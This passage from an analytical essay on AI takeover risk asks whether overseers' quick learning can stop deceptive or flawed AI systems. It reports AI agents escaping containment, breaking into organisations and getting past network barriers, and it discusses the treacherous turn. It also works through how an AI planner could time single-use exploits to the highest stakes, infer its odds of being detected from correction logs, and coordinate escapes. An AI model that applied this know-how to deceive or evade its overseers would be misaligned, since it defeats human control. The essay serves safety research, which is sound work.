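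An exploit can also stay hidden without fooling anyone. If nobody was asking about the accounts in Manila, there was no need to persuade anyone that they were legitimate. People learn to recognise an exploit by discovering that it has fooled them, so they learn nothing from an account that no one looks at.

People might even do the preparation themselves. If they want more data centres, automated factories and AI systems with wider authority, a system that would later misuse these things only has to wait for them. A system does not need to have goals or wait for an opportunity to cause harm this way. If it has produced a design with a fatal flaw, the engineers who build the design do the preparation, openly and with funding.

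While the system is acting, people may know exactly what it is doing. A takeover at this stage requires them to be too slow or too weak to stop it. Surprise helps the system, but may need to last only hours.

**Keeping hold** of what it took requires no deception if the system has really won. In Bostrom's overt phase, the system stops hiding because secrecy no longer matters. The Bangladesh thieves never had that kind of power, but the police still could not get all the money back after they knew about the theft.

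So no stage of a takeover requires a single deception to last as long as the harm. The takeover may need a mistaken approval at the start and perhaps long concealment afterwards. The vigilance argument applies mainly to the concealment, so it is weakest where permission makes concealment unnecessary.

### Four ways to be in a position to win

How quickly the acting stage goes depends on how many systems take part. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, sorts the possibilities by what he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

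- In a *unilateral* advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- In a *coordination* advantage, a set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- In a *short-term correlation* advantage, people would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a relatively short period, even without coordinating.
- In a *long-term correlation* advantage, the same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a relatively long period.

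Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI system, so that none ever gets a unilateral advantage. But they may need other AI systems to do this. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and checking an assistant whose behaviour nobody understands might take another AI. People would then still be vulnerable to the systems acting together, even if they were safe from each one alone.

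Coordination requires a way to communicate, so Carlsmith suggests denying AI systems unmonitored channels. Keeping the systems ignorant of human psychology would not stop them from communicating, since they could still exchange messages about other subjects, such as server capacity.

Whether the period is short or long matters most to premise 4. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from a laboratory, copies itself and seeks power on servers in one country. Another agent later does the same in a different country, perhaps without knowing about the first. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they have to deal with both at once if the gap is only a few days.

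Suppose people would lose control if ten escaped agents were at large at the same time, and they need three months to contain each one. If agents escape independently, at an average rate of one a month, the earlier formula for overlapping exploits gives an average of three at large and a chance of about one in 900 that ten or more are at large at a given moment. If ten escape in the same week, all ten are at large before people have contained any.

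Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that many agents would seek power at exactly the same moment without coordinating. But a war or a natural disaster could make seeking power attractive to many of them at once. One agent's attempt could do the same if the others wanted a share of the spoils or feared that its failure would leave them worse off. A commenter on the essay thought almost any outside event might serve as a signal.

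A set of agents that could win even with widely spaced attempts would be more worrying, because it would need less luck with timing. But Carlsmith also thinks this situation is easier to avoid, since people have longer to notice and correct each attempt. The vigilance argument fits this case best, because if catastrophe always required many separate failures over a long period, a system that could not adapt to what people had learned would be at a serious disadvantage. Premise 4 in effect assumes that AI systems never reach a position from which they could win faster than that.

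Carlsmith's categories all concern systems that seek power, so they leave out disasters that no person or AI system intended. Correlation matters in those disasters too. If a thousand cities use copies of the same design system, their engineers may all approve the same hidden flaw in the same month, leaving the cities to deal with a thousand failures at once.

A decisive advantage also doesn't appear on a particular day. In practice, Carlsmith notes, each new system might be more likely than the last to succeed if it tried. Overseers may therefore not know when they can no longer learn from a mistake.

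### Harm that builds slowly

Several writers expect AI to do its worst damage gradually, over years. This gives a defender of premise 4 a better argument than the historical cases do, because if *H* is 20 years, almost any exploit will be discovered in time. But these writers' accounts differ in how much they depend on anyone being deceived.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a world in which people train AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force might end up reducing reported crime instead of actual crime. The figures improve while the things people care about slowly get worse. People are left with a lasting false belief, but there is no single trick for them to recognise. The systems don't need to know much about people either, because this works whenever people judge by the figures.

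The other half of Christiano's account concerns systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that serves them. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Christiano imagines a conflict, natural disaster or serious cyberattack that causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures make the disturbance larger, more systems fail, and people can no longer recover. Although this scenario starts slowly, people have to learn enough before the shock, because the final failure may happen too fast to correct.

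*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes a route to catastrophe that involves no deception. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to what they want. People could understand this and still keep handing work to AI, because any company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals.

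Epistemic vigilance doesn't protect against that, because people have no false belief to correct. Another comment under Carlsmith's essay makes a related point. The commenter thinks the most likely near-term failure begins when growing AI capability displaces meaningful human control, before any group of AI systems has a decisive advantage. People may fail to stop this process because they can't or because they won't.

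Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes a middle position. She contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with one that accumulates, as many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. These harms include manipulation and false information, but also economic disruption and insecure computer systems, so better detection of deception would remove only part of the danger.

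These accounts make premise 4 more plausible as a description of how catastrophe usually happens, but they don't show that it holds for every exploit, because the possibility of a slow disaster doesn't rule out a fast one. They also make the argument's conclusion less valuable, because if people can lose control without being deceived, a system that cannot deceive them for long may still contribute to that loss.

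Brief deceptions can also cause harm that builds slowly. Suppose each exploit wins an AI system a new permission before people discover it, and they then withdraw 93% of those permissions, the share of the targeted money that Bangladesh Bank blocked or recovered. At the earlier rate of ten exploits a month, the system would still gain about eight lasting permissions a year, even if people discovered every exploit within a day.

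## When an exploit that works only once would be used

In the calculations so far, exploits arrive at random and fool people about whatever decision they happen to be facing. A system that plans can instead hold back an exploit that will stop working once people notice it, and wait for a decision worth using it on.

Spies have long had to decide when to use an advantage they could lose by using it. A double agent can tell the enemy one enormous lie, but the enemy will probably never believe him again. A country that has broken an enemy's code can use what it reads to stop an attack, but if it stops too many, the enemy will change the code. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats these as the same problem of when a government should risk such a resource and when it should keep it for something more important.

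One of Axelrod's examples is Ultra, the intelligence Britain got from reading secret German messages in the Second World War. Anthony Cave Brown claimed that the German air raid on Coventry succeeded because the British chose to protect Ultra instead of acting on it. Axelrod notes that Michael Howard and David Kahn deny that the British deliberately sacrificed Coventry.

Axelrod also describes a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. A player who accepts the first roll wins $7 on average. Holding out for a three or more raises the average to $8.25, but a player who insists on a six loses $3 on average. Axelrod proved that the best policy for problems of this type is to set a threshold for the stakes in advance and use the resource when they reach it.

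### What a saved exploit is worth

In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to attacks on computers. Their attacker knows a way to exploit a weakness in a target's system and has to choose when to use it. Time passes in periods of, say, a year, and the model has these parts:

- *s*, the stakes, is what the attacker would gain by using the exploit in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes. It doesn't know next year's, but it knows how likely each level is.
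- *T* is the threshold. The attacker uses the exploit whenever *s* is at least *T*.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain on the occasions when the attacker does use it.
- *w* is the discount, which makes later gains count for less. At 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.
- *S*, the *stealth*, is the probability that the exploit still works next period if the attacker uses it now.
- *P*, the *persistence*, is the probability that it still works next period if the attacker doesn't use it now.

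For example, if the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, an attacker that acts only when they reach at least 5 will act one year in three and gain 5.5 on average when it does.

Let *V* be the value of having the exploit at the start of a period, before the attacker sees the stakes. If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains *G*(*T*) on average and keeps a working exploit with probability *S*, which adds *wSV*. If they don't, it gains nothing now but keeps the exploit with probability *P*, which is worth *wPV*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

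*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)·(*G*(*T*) + *wSV*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*))·*wPV*.

*V* appears on both sides because an attacker whose exploit survives is back where it started. Moving every term with *V* to the left gives

*V*·[(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)·*w*(*P* − *S*)] = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)·*G*(*T*),

and dividing by the bracket gives the formula:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)·*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)·*w*(*P* − *S*)].

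In an example where the stakes range from 1 to 6, let *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.4 and the threshold be 4. The stakes are at least 4 half the time, and the average gain is then 5, so the numerator is 2.5. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46. The exploit is therefore worth 5.43, as Axelrod and Iliev report. A threshold of 3 gives a slightly higher value, 5.77, and a threshold of 6 gives a much lower one, 2.94.

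Using an exploit lowers the attacker's chance of still having it next period from *P* to *S*. The attacker therefore gives up *w*(*P* − *S*)*V* by using it, and should act only when the stakes are higher than that. If using the exploit doesn't make people any more likely to discover it, *S* equals *P* and the attacker loses nothing. The loss grows as the gap between *P* and *S* widens.

### An exploit that dies on first use

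The vigilance argument relies on people learning from an exploit that has fooled them. If they learn perfectly, so that no exploit works twice, *S* is zero.

Stakes from 1 to 6 vary too little to represent international affairs, where a few events matter far more than the rest, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If these are equally likely and *w* is 0.9, their formula gives the following values, with the best threshold in each column in bold.

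| Threshold | *P* = 0.1, *S* = 0 | *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0 | *P* = 1, *S* = 0 | *P* = 0.8, *S* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10.50** | 10.50 | 10.50 | **37.50** |
| 2 | 10.49 | 11.74 | 12.16 | 36.90 |
| 4 | 10.31 | 13.16 | 14.29 | 35.71 |
| 8 | 9.77 | 14.58 | 16.97 | 33.33 |
| 16 | 8.51 | **15.38** | 20.00 | 28.57 |
| 32 | 5.77 | 13.33 | **21.33** | 19.05 |

An exploit that will probably be useless next year (*P* = 0.1) is worth using whatever the stakes. One that will probably still work next year if unused (*P* = 0.8) is worth saving for stakes of 16 or more, and one that would work forever if unused is worth saving for stakes of 32. In the last column, using the exploit doesn't change its chance of still working later, so the best threshold falls back to 1.

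Quick learning still helps overseers a lot. When *P* is 0.8, it cuts the exploit's value to a hostile planner from 37.5 to 15.4. It also changes when people first see the exploit. A planner with a reusable exploit uses it straight away, at average stakes of 10.5. If the exploit works only once, the planner waits for stakes of 16 or 32, which average 24. The more likely an exploit is to stop working after one use, the higher the stakes for which a planner saves it, so quick learning can delay a deception until it would do the most harm.

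For the worst outcomes, learning may not help. Suppose that only a 32 is a catastrophe and the planner cares about nothing less. It waits for a 32, and each year without one brings a 20% chance that somebody finds and fixes the weakness. The planner has a 50% chance of getting its 32 in time. It would have the same chance with the reusable exploit in the last column, because what people learn from a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. In this case the planner's chance depends only on *P*, and *S* has no effect.

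Overseers can lower *P* by looking for exploits that nobody has used yet. With *P* at 0.1, the same planner's chance of catastrophe falls from 50% to 18%. Axelrod and Iliev point out that searching harder for software flaws makes each one less persistent, so attackers use them sooner and at lower stakes. Premise 2 of the vigilance argument instead concerns people learning to recognise an exploit from having been fooled by it.

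Some flaws stay usable for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite figures showing that, over three years, others independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Axelrod adds in *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack* that browser flaws have often existed for months or even years before anyone corrects them.

Overseers can also remove the reason to save an exploit by making the stakes more even. If every occasion were worth 10.5, a planner would gain nothing by waiting. Axelrod made this point about treaties in 1979, noting that countries can sometimes divide a withdrawal or a disarmament into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side ever has a special reason to break the agreement by surprise. Capping what any one decision can do has the same effect on a planner and also limits the damage.

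### Does anybody behave like this?

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to several cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet needed all four of the previously unknown software flaws it used, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also made it very stealthy, partly by preventing the control panel from showing that the centrifuges were changing speed, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The model predicts early use, which is apparently what happened.

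Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important before it halted exports of rare-earth materials in 2010. Japan had detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of these materials, which manufacturers need for cars and electronics, and Japan released the captain within three days of the halt. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do this to them again. China could probably have kept its power over them for years if it hadn't used it.

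These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was easy to notice and looked hastily prepared, and under the model it is normally better to wait before using such an attack. Axelrod and Iliev explain that the stakes were high because Iran presumably felt it had to show it was not passive. That may be true, but almost any early attack could be explained this way.

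In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin similarly argue that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, since every situation seems to be high-stakes in a polarised political environment. They also object that the model treats tomorrow's stakes as independent of today's and leaves out what an attacker loses when its target finds out.

Paulson and Griffin's model includes those losses. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, an attacker should strike at once or never, because waiting only reduces the value of a worthwhile attack. If gains rise and fall at random, the best moment depends on how much they move. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten steps each, it was typically the last step when gains moved by 5 at a time, but usually about one step after the start when they moved by 50. However, Paulson and Griffin picked the best moment in each run after seeing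 the whole run, which no attacker could do, so these results are little evidence of how long a real planner would wait.

Adding a penalty for getting caught does little to reassure overseers. Suppose the planner loses 20 if it is caught, perhaps because its overseers retrain it. In the single-use example, the exploit is then not worth using on any occasion below 32. A loss of 40 would deter the planner completely, unless success would leave its overseers unable to impose the loss. Punishment is therefore least effective against an attempt to take control, though it works well against small deceptions.

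The stakes an AI system faces would probably rise over time rather than vary at random, because developers who release a system in stages give it more authority as it behaves well. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who repeatedly reports to a decision-maker who may secretly have different interests. (With AI, the worry is usually about the adviser.) If the possible conflict is large enough, the arrangement that suits both sides best starts with small stakes and raises them, because a biased decision-maker will behave well now to get good information about bigger decisions later.

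It also leaves the biggest temptation until the end. In one example from Atakan and colleagues, each of ten rounds matters four times as much as the one before, so the last round accounts for three quarters of the total stakes. A decision-maker that has behaved perfectly for nine rounds still has a 50% chance of acting on its own interests in the tenth.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the more familiar problem of whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, such as an adviser who earns trust by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The theory describes when someone benefits from using up such a reputation. An adviser with hidden motives who expects more important decisions later has a reason to stay truthful until they arrive.

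Axelrod and Iliev warn targets not to judge their vulnerability by what they see while the stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may already have the exploit and be waiting for higher stakes to use it.

### Whether timing needs a human model

A defender of the vigilance argument has a very good reply, which is that the planner in the model knows a lot about people. To save an exploit sensibly, it has to know that using the exploit will reveal it, which means predicting what people will notice and how they will respond. It also has to know which occasions matter. Axelrod and Iliev assume this knowledge. Their attacker knows the current stakes and how likely each level of future stakes is, and can estimate both stealth and persistence. They add that both depend on the target's vigilance.

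Under the definition used here, a prediction of what overseers will do after an exploit fools them counts as a human model. So a system with no human model could not save its exploits for the moment when they would do the most harm. It would use each one whenever it came up, and quick learning by overseers would then work as described in the vigilance argument.

Neither I nor Axelrod's planner could fault this as a definition, but it is hard to apply in practice because much of the knowledge can come from records that contain no psychology.

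Stealth is the easiest part to learn. Suppose a system that designs railway stations has a log showing which of its past designs engineers accepted. In the log, it finds three shortcuts that engineers accepted until they traced a fault to each one, and never accepted again. A standard rule for estimating a probability from a few cases (adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure) gives a fourth shortcut a one-in-five chance of surviving discovery. With *S* = 0.2 and *P* = 0.8, the best threshold in the single-use example is still 16, so three corrections are enough to make waiting the better policy.

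That log records no beliefs or wishes. In the same way, a program that runs a power station could learn that an emergency battery works only once, and save it for the worst power cut. Counting the log as a human model would again mean keeping the system from learning which of its designs people rejected.

The system can also learn about the stakes from its work. The *s* in the formula is what the planner gains, so the planner needs to know which occasions matter to *it*. If it gains from getting more of its designs built, it can use the budget in each specification to estimate how much an approval is worth. What matters to the system may not matter to people. A system that cares only about elegant proofs, for example, might save its best exploit for an obscure lemma and do people little harm. With physical projects, though, high stakes for the system tend to mean high stakes for people, because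 the projects that use the most money, steel or energy are often the ones that can hurt the most people.

Persistence is much harder for the system to learn, and its ignorance gives overseers some protection. Logs cover only the exploits it has used, and *P* concerns unused ones, so the system would have to leave exploits alone for various lengths of time and then try them. If it underestimates persistence, it will use its exploits too early. In the single-use example, it holds out for 16 or more only if it puts *P* above about two thirds. But it might make a fair guess from how often the checks change. If the engineers' test suite has changed twice in 100 rounds, a weakness in it will probably still be there next round.

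Developers can withhold these records. Drexler's proposal to restart a system from a saved state after each task would stop it from building up a history of corrections, as long as nobody puts that history into the task or the training data. Restarting might also help because a system that cares only about its current task has a discount *w* of zero, so it places no value on using the exploit later and has no reason to wait. This protection depends on the system's goals, so it would work even if the system understood people perfectly, but it would fail if the system cared about what happened after the restart.

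### Exploits used blindly

Suppose the defender is right and the system cannot time anything. It uses its exploits on whatever occasions come up, a share *q* of which are critical, meaning that a deception at that point leads to catastrophe. Each use misses the critical occasions with probability 1 − *q*. If overseers close the whole class of exploits after *N* uses, and the uses are independent, the chance that at least one of them hits a critical occasion is

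1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If one occasion in 1,000 is critical and the system uses 100 exploits once each, the chance that at least one use falls on a critical occasion is about 9.5%. Overseers who learn quickly enough to close the class after ten exploits cut that chance to about 1%. However, *N* is the number of uses, so an exploit that works ten times before anyone notices it adds ten to *N*. A hundred such exploits would make 1,000 uses, and the chance would be 63%.

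A planner would succeed far more often with far fewer exploits. If it has a single exploit with a 99.9% chance of surviving from one occasion to the next while unused, and it waits for a critical occasion, it succeeds half the time. A blind system would need nearly 700 exploits to match that. Taking away a system's ability to time its deceptions therefore greatly reduces the risk, although a 9.5% chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

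The blind calculation also assumes that exploits are no more likely to cause failures at critical moments than at other times. Many flaws are more likely to cause failures then, even if nobody planned it. The electrician's thin cable can power a lamp for years but overheat under a heavy load, which is most likely on the coldest night of winter, when the whole family is home with every heater on. Testing can make this worse. If developers discard each design that fails at ordinary loads, the remaining flawed designs fail only at loads nobody tried.

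Suppose this raises the chance that each use of an exploit does its damage on a critical occasion from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The chance of catastrophe after 100 uses then rises from 9.5% to 63%, even though the system still has no information about people.

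## Whether small failures would give warning first

A system that uses its exploits blindly would use most of them on occasions that hardly matter. If one occasion in 1,000 is critical, it would fool its overseers an average of 999 times before the deception that led to catastrophe. This suggests a reply that doesn't depend on premise 4. Overseers would catch a system so bad at deceiving people early, while it had done little harm, and would redesign it or switch it off long before anything irreversible happened.

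### The sordid stumble

The reply resembles an old objection to Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Ben Goertzel, who works on an open-source project to build human-level AI, reviewed *Superintelligence*, the book in which Bostrom describes this. Goertzel (2015) concedes that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think one especially likely. He suggests experiments on AI systems less intelligent than people to find out when they turn on their makers and whether a good relationship with their makers makes a difference.

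He went further in 2016, writing that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to learn to have human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets complicated. The passage is quoted in *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. On this view, an AI with bad values would probably give itself away before it learned to hide them. People sometimes call this kind of early slip a "sordid stumble".

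Goertzel's optimism rests on a thesis set out in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, that if people teach an AI their values interactively while its intelligence grows towards the human level, it will probably adopt those values for real. This requires the AI to have a very good model of humans. Anyone who uses the stumble to defend AI without human models therefore relies on the claim that faking values is hard, but leaves out the teaching that Goertzel proposed to make faking unnecessary.

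But the half borrowed from Goertzel fits an AI kept ignorant of people better than it fits the systems he had in mind. An ordinary AI learns about people as it gets smarter, so it may be bad at lying only briefly. An AI kept ignorant of people could become excellent at engineering and still be very bad at hiding what it had done, for as long as the ignorance lasted.

In the invented transit example, when the system had no model of the engineers, they caught 19 bad designs for each one they missed. That many rejections would give them good reason to distrust the next design. When the system had a model of the engineers, they caught only one bad design for every three they missed, so they would get much less warning.

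Some faults give no warning because they haven't yet caused anything to go wrong. In an online discussion of Bostrom and Goertzel, one commenter imagined an AI that cares only about smiles. Until it sees a practical way to replace people with something that smiles more, it honestly tries to make them happy. There is no lie to catch during this time, and people may come to trust the AI more than they trust each other. The electrician could also build up trust this way, without any bad intent. If he starts with small flats, where thin cable is adequate, he can wire 50 of them without a failure before someone hires him to wire a hospital, where it isn't.

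### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He said people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. But they couldn't learn from a mistake that killed them, and he thought most of the danger came from this.

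In 2026 he wrote about the subject again, at length and angrily, because he thought critics kept answering a claim he hadn't made, that earlier experience teaches nothing. He suggested the name "Irretrievability Problem" to make the idea harder to misunderstand. He argues that people can learn from earlier cases, but that this may not be enough because the fatal case will differ from all of them.

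One of his examples is Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. It worked for six years, until its battery began to deteriorate. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent an update to stop the battery from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have corrected the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

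Engineers could use the radio link to fix most software faults on the Viking lander, but not a fault that cut the link itself. Overseers of AI systems also depend on particular channels, such as logs, test results and the ability to retrain. If a failure damages those, the learning lag becomes endless, however quickly people learned from earlier failures. This can happen without intent. The Viking update wasn't meant to cut off the lander, and an AI that knew nothing about people could also corrupt its own logs by accident.

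Some readers thought Viking 1 was a poor example because the mistake happened on Earth, where more care might have prevented it. One asked why nobody had tested the update on a replica. This objection works less well against another of Yudkowsky's examples, the Mars Observer. NASA lost contact with that probe in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightlessness, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber, but they can't make it weightless for 11 months on the ground.

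Paul Christiano had already answered the 2022 version of Yudkowsky's argument. He agreed that some failures would be final, but accused Yudkowsky of wrongly concluding from this that people can learn nothing from experiments before the critical try. Christiano expected people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added what amounts to the sordid stumble argument, that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to try again.

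Joe Carlsmith made a similar point in his 2024 essay on first critical tries. People might, for example, catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. He also pointed out that people sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He thinks that whether such conditions exist for advanced AI is a separate question from whether there is a critical try.

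### How much learning is enough

Several readers of the 2026 essay concluded that both sides accept that some failure would be final and that earlier failures teach something, but disagree about how much of the lesson carries over. One reader complained that the essay doesn't specify how much. Another thought the critics still hadn't addressed whether the lessons would be enough, just as telling a painter that selling pictures brings in money doesn't answer whether she will sell enough to pay the rent.

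Others asked whether the deceiver has the same problem. An AI that tries to take over also has to succeed the first time, against opponents it can't practise on. Yudkowsky cites France's defeat in 1940 as a war that gave the loser no second try, but Germany also had only one try, and it won. On this view, people can make mistakes and still win if they do better than the AI. An AI that couldn't predict people would be at a serious disadvantage.

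The reader who argued this also gave a reason why a warning may not help. He was very sceptical that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later attempts for good. If they don't, other AI systems can try again, and people have to stop every attempt. An AI that causes harm by accident keeps producing designs until someone stops it, without trying to defeat anyone.

Yet another commenter supplied some useful mathematics. If dangerous occasions keep coming, it isn't enough for each to be less dangerous than the last. When the chance of disaster on the *n*th occasion shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*, and the occasions are independent, disaster is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Suppose the first occasion carries a 5% chance:

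| What people learn from each escape | Chance of disaster within 20 occasions | Within 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the chance stays at 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Enough to cut it to 5%/*n* | 17% | 31% |
| Enough to halve it every time | 9.7% | 9.7% |

People in the middle row learn from every escape and cut the danger to a hundredth of its original level by the hundredth occasion, but they are still not safe in the long run. Even people in the bottom row, who learn extraordinarily well, face a total risk of nearly 10%, more than half of it from the first occasion.

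### Whether closing one trick prepares people for the next

After 1979, the United States kept training tapes out of its main warning system, but three more incidents occurred in 1980. People had removed one cause of false alarms and learned little about the others.

France had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It began building the Maginot Line in 1929, with underground railways to supply the forts and even air conditioning for the soldiers. Yudkowsky thinks these forts would easily have stopped the Germans in the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days to get through it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940 and France fell. (One reader, citing a military historian, objected that the line was supposed to push any attack north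 into the Low Countries, where the French army would be waiting. That makes it a better fortification than its reputation suggests, but the Ardennes was still open.)

Overseers can estimate how well past exploits have prepared them for the next one. Suppose they have discovered 40 exploits and sorted them into kinds, and ten of the exploits are each the only one of its kind. The chance that the next exploit will be of a new kind is then roughly 10 in 40, or 25%. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Closing old exploits helps prepare overseers for the next one if almost every new exploit is a variation on a familiar kind, but it does little if half of them are still unique.

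The method counts only exploits that people have discovered, so it leaves out any that are unusually hard to notice. It also assumes that future exploits will come from the same mixture as past ones, and Yudkowsky's main objection is that they won't.

### Small stakes and large ones

Yudkowsky writes that you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a thief who can think will pay back the ten. He also expects that some problems won't exist yet in weaker systems. In 2022 he gave the example of an AI that learns to look well behaved in order to fool its programmers. If this problem appears about as early as the average problem with superintelligence, roughly half of those problems will first appear after it, when the AI's good behaviour no longer proves much.

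Developers could try to produce those later problems early, in a laboratory, much as Goertzel suggested. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresee the right problems, create them in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in a stronger one. He suspects that doing all three would be rather hard.

Small trials are more reliable evidence of what an AI will do later if it has no model of humans. The thief pays back ten dollars because he knows that somebody is deciding whether to lend him more. An AI that has no idea anyone is watching can't behave better because of it, which largely removes one of the two reasons to distrust small trials. It may still learn from its records that some projects matter more than others, but that takes time, and developers can withhold the records.

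The other reason is that a system can pass its tests and then fail under different conditions, even without deceiving anyone. Conditions in space differed from those in the Mars Observer's tests on Earth, and a fault that could not develop in a few days on the ground had 11 months to develop on the way to Mars. Similarly, a tram design that works in a village may fail in a city of ten million.

Even when trial conditions match real ones, small trials support only modest claims. If a system makes 1,000 independent decisions without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the system would need about three million decisions without a failure. A developer could collect that many from a program that routes parcels, but not from one that designs railways, because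 testing each design would mean building a railway.

### Lessons that nobody survives

A person who dies from a mistake learns nothing from it, but a population can still adapt because others survive. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs discussed this kind of adaptation in a 1979 paper on arms races between species. According to their "life–dinner principle", a rabbit runs faster than a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Natural selection acts more strongly on rabbits because a rabbit that loses the race has no more offspring, while a fox that loses can still have cubs later.

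In ordinary development, selection acts harder on a system's flaws than on the people looking for them, even though people have the most to lose. Overseers discard or retrain a version of the system when they catch it producing flawed work, but if they miss a flaw, they usually lose some time or money and keep their jobs.

Dawkins and Krebs also described an exception they called the rare enemy effect. The usual example is the anglerfish, which dangles a worm-like lure in front of its mouth and eats the fish that come to investigate. Being eaten is as bad for a small fish as it is for a rabbit, but most small fish never meet an anglerfish. If one worm in 10,000 is a lure, a fish that refused every worm would give up 9,999 meals to avoid one death, and would starve first. The trick can therefore keep working as long as anglerfish remain rare, even though their prey have had millions of years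 to adapt to it.

Critical exploits might be rare. If an overseer approves 400 outputs a week, and one output in 100,000 hides a serious danger, the overseer would encounter a dangerous output about once every five years. Meanwhile, the overseer has a queue to clear every week, and careful checking makes it longer. In every year without a disaster, a company that checked everything thoroughly would fall behind one that didn't.

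People have some advantages over fish. An overseer can learn about an exploit without being fooled by it, because people can read about what happened to others, run drills and work out dangers that nobody has met. But some people must survive with enough control to act on what they know. People could learn a great deal from an AI accident that killed a million of them, but only after the catastrophe had happened. If they permanently lost control, they might learn everything about what went wrong and still be unable to use it.

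### Warnings that people had and didn't use

A warning helps only if people act on it. According to Yudkowsky, French war games had suggested that Germany might attack through the Ardennes, but the military command disregarded them.

A commenter on his essay told a similar story about the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986. According to the commenter, at least two people had independently worked out in classified reports how a reactor of this type could explode in those circumstances. The technical fix seemed too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals forbade operators from getting close to the dangerous state. But the control room didn't display the figure operators needed to judge how close they were, which had to be calculated by a computer in another building. If this account is right, the Soviet nuclear industry knew about the danger in time but didn't fix the design until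 after the explosion.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a better guide to how AI developers respond. OpenAI introduced faster alerts and closer monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it paused work on its most capable models when another model got past its network barriers in September. These measures cost money and took time in a very competitive business, so they are better evidence that OpenAI learned from the incidents than an apology would be.

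The harm also seems to have been smaller the second time, when the model gained only limited access to the internet. This may be a sign that people were learning, but two incidents in different circumstances can't establish a trend.

The same sequence also counts against the reply. The September failure came two months after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. In both cases, a model reached systems outside the ones it was supposed to stay in. OpenAI had tightened security in between but evidently had not found every weak point.

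It's harder to tell what anyone else learned from the incidents. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, has accepted short delays in developing new models. But a company worried about the general pace of AI might have accepted them without any break-ins. If careful companies lose ground each time they act on a warning, as OpenAI said it did in September, they may act on fewer warnings.

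Most of these incidents were also easy to recognise as failures once somebody noticed them, and people at Hugging Face did not need to be persuaded that an attack was bad. A convincing design with a hidden flaw gives people much less to react to. Faster alerts and a quick way to stop the model would not help with the household fuse that fails after two years.
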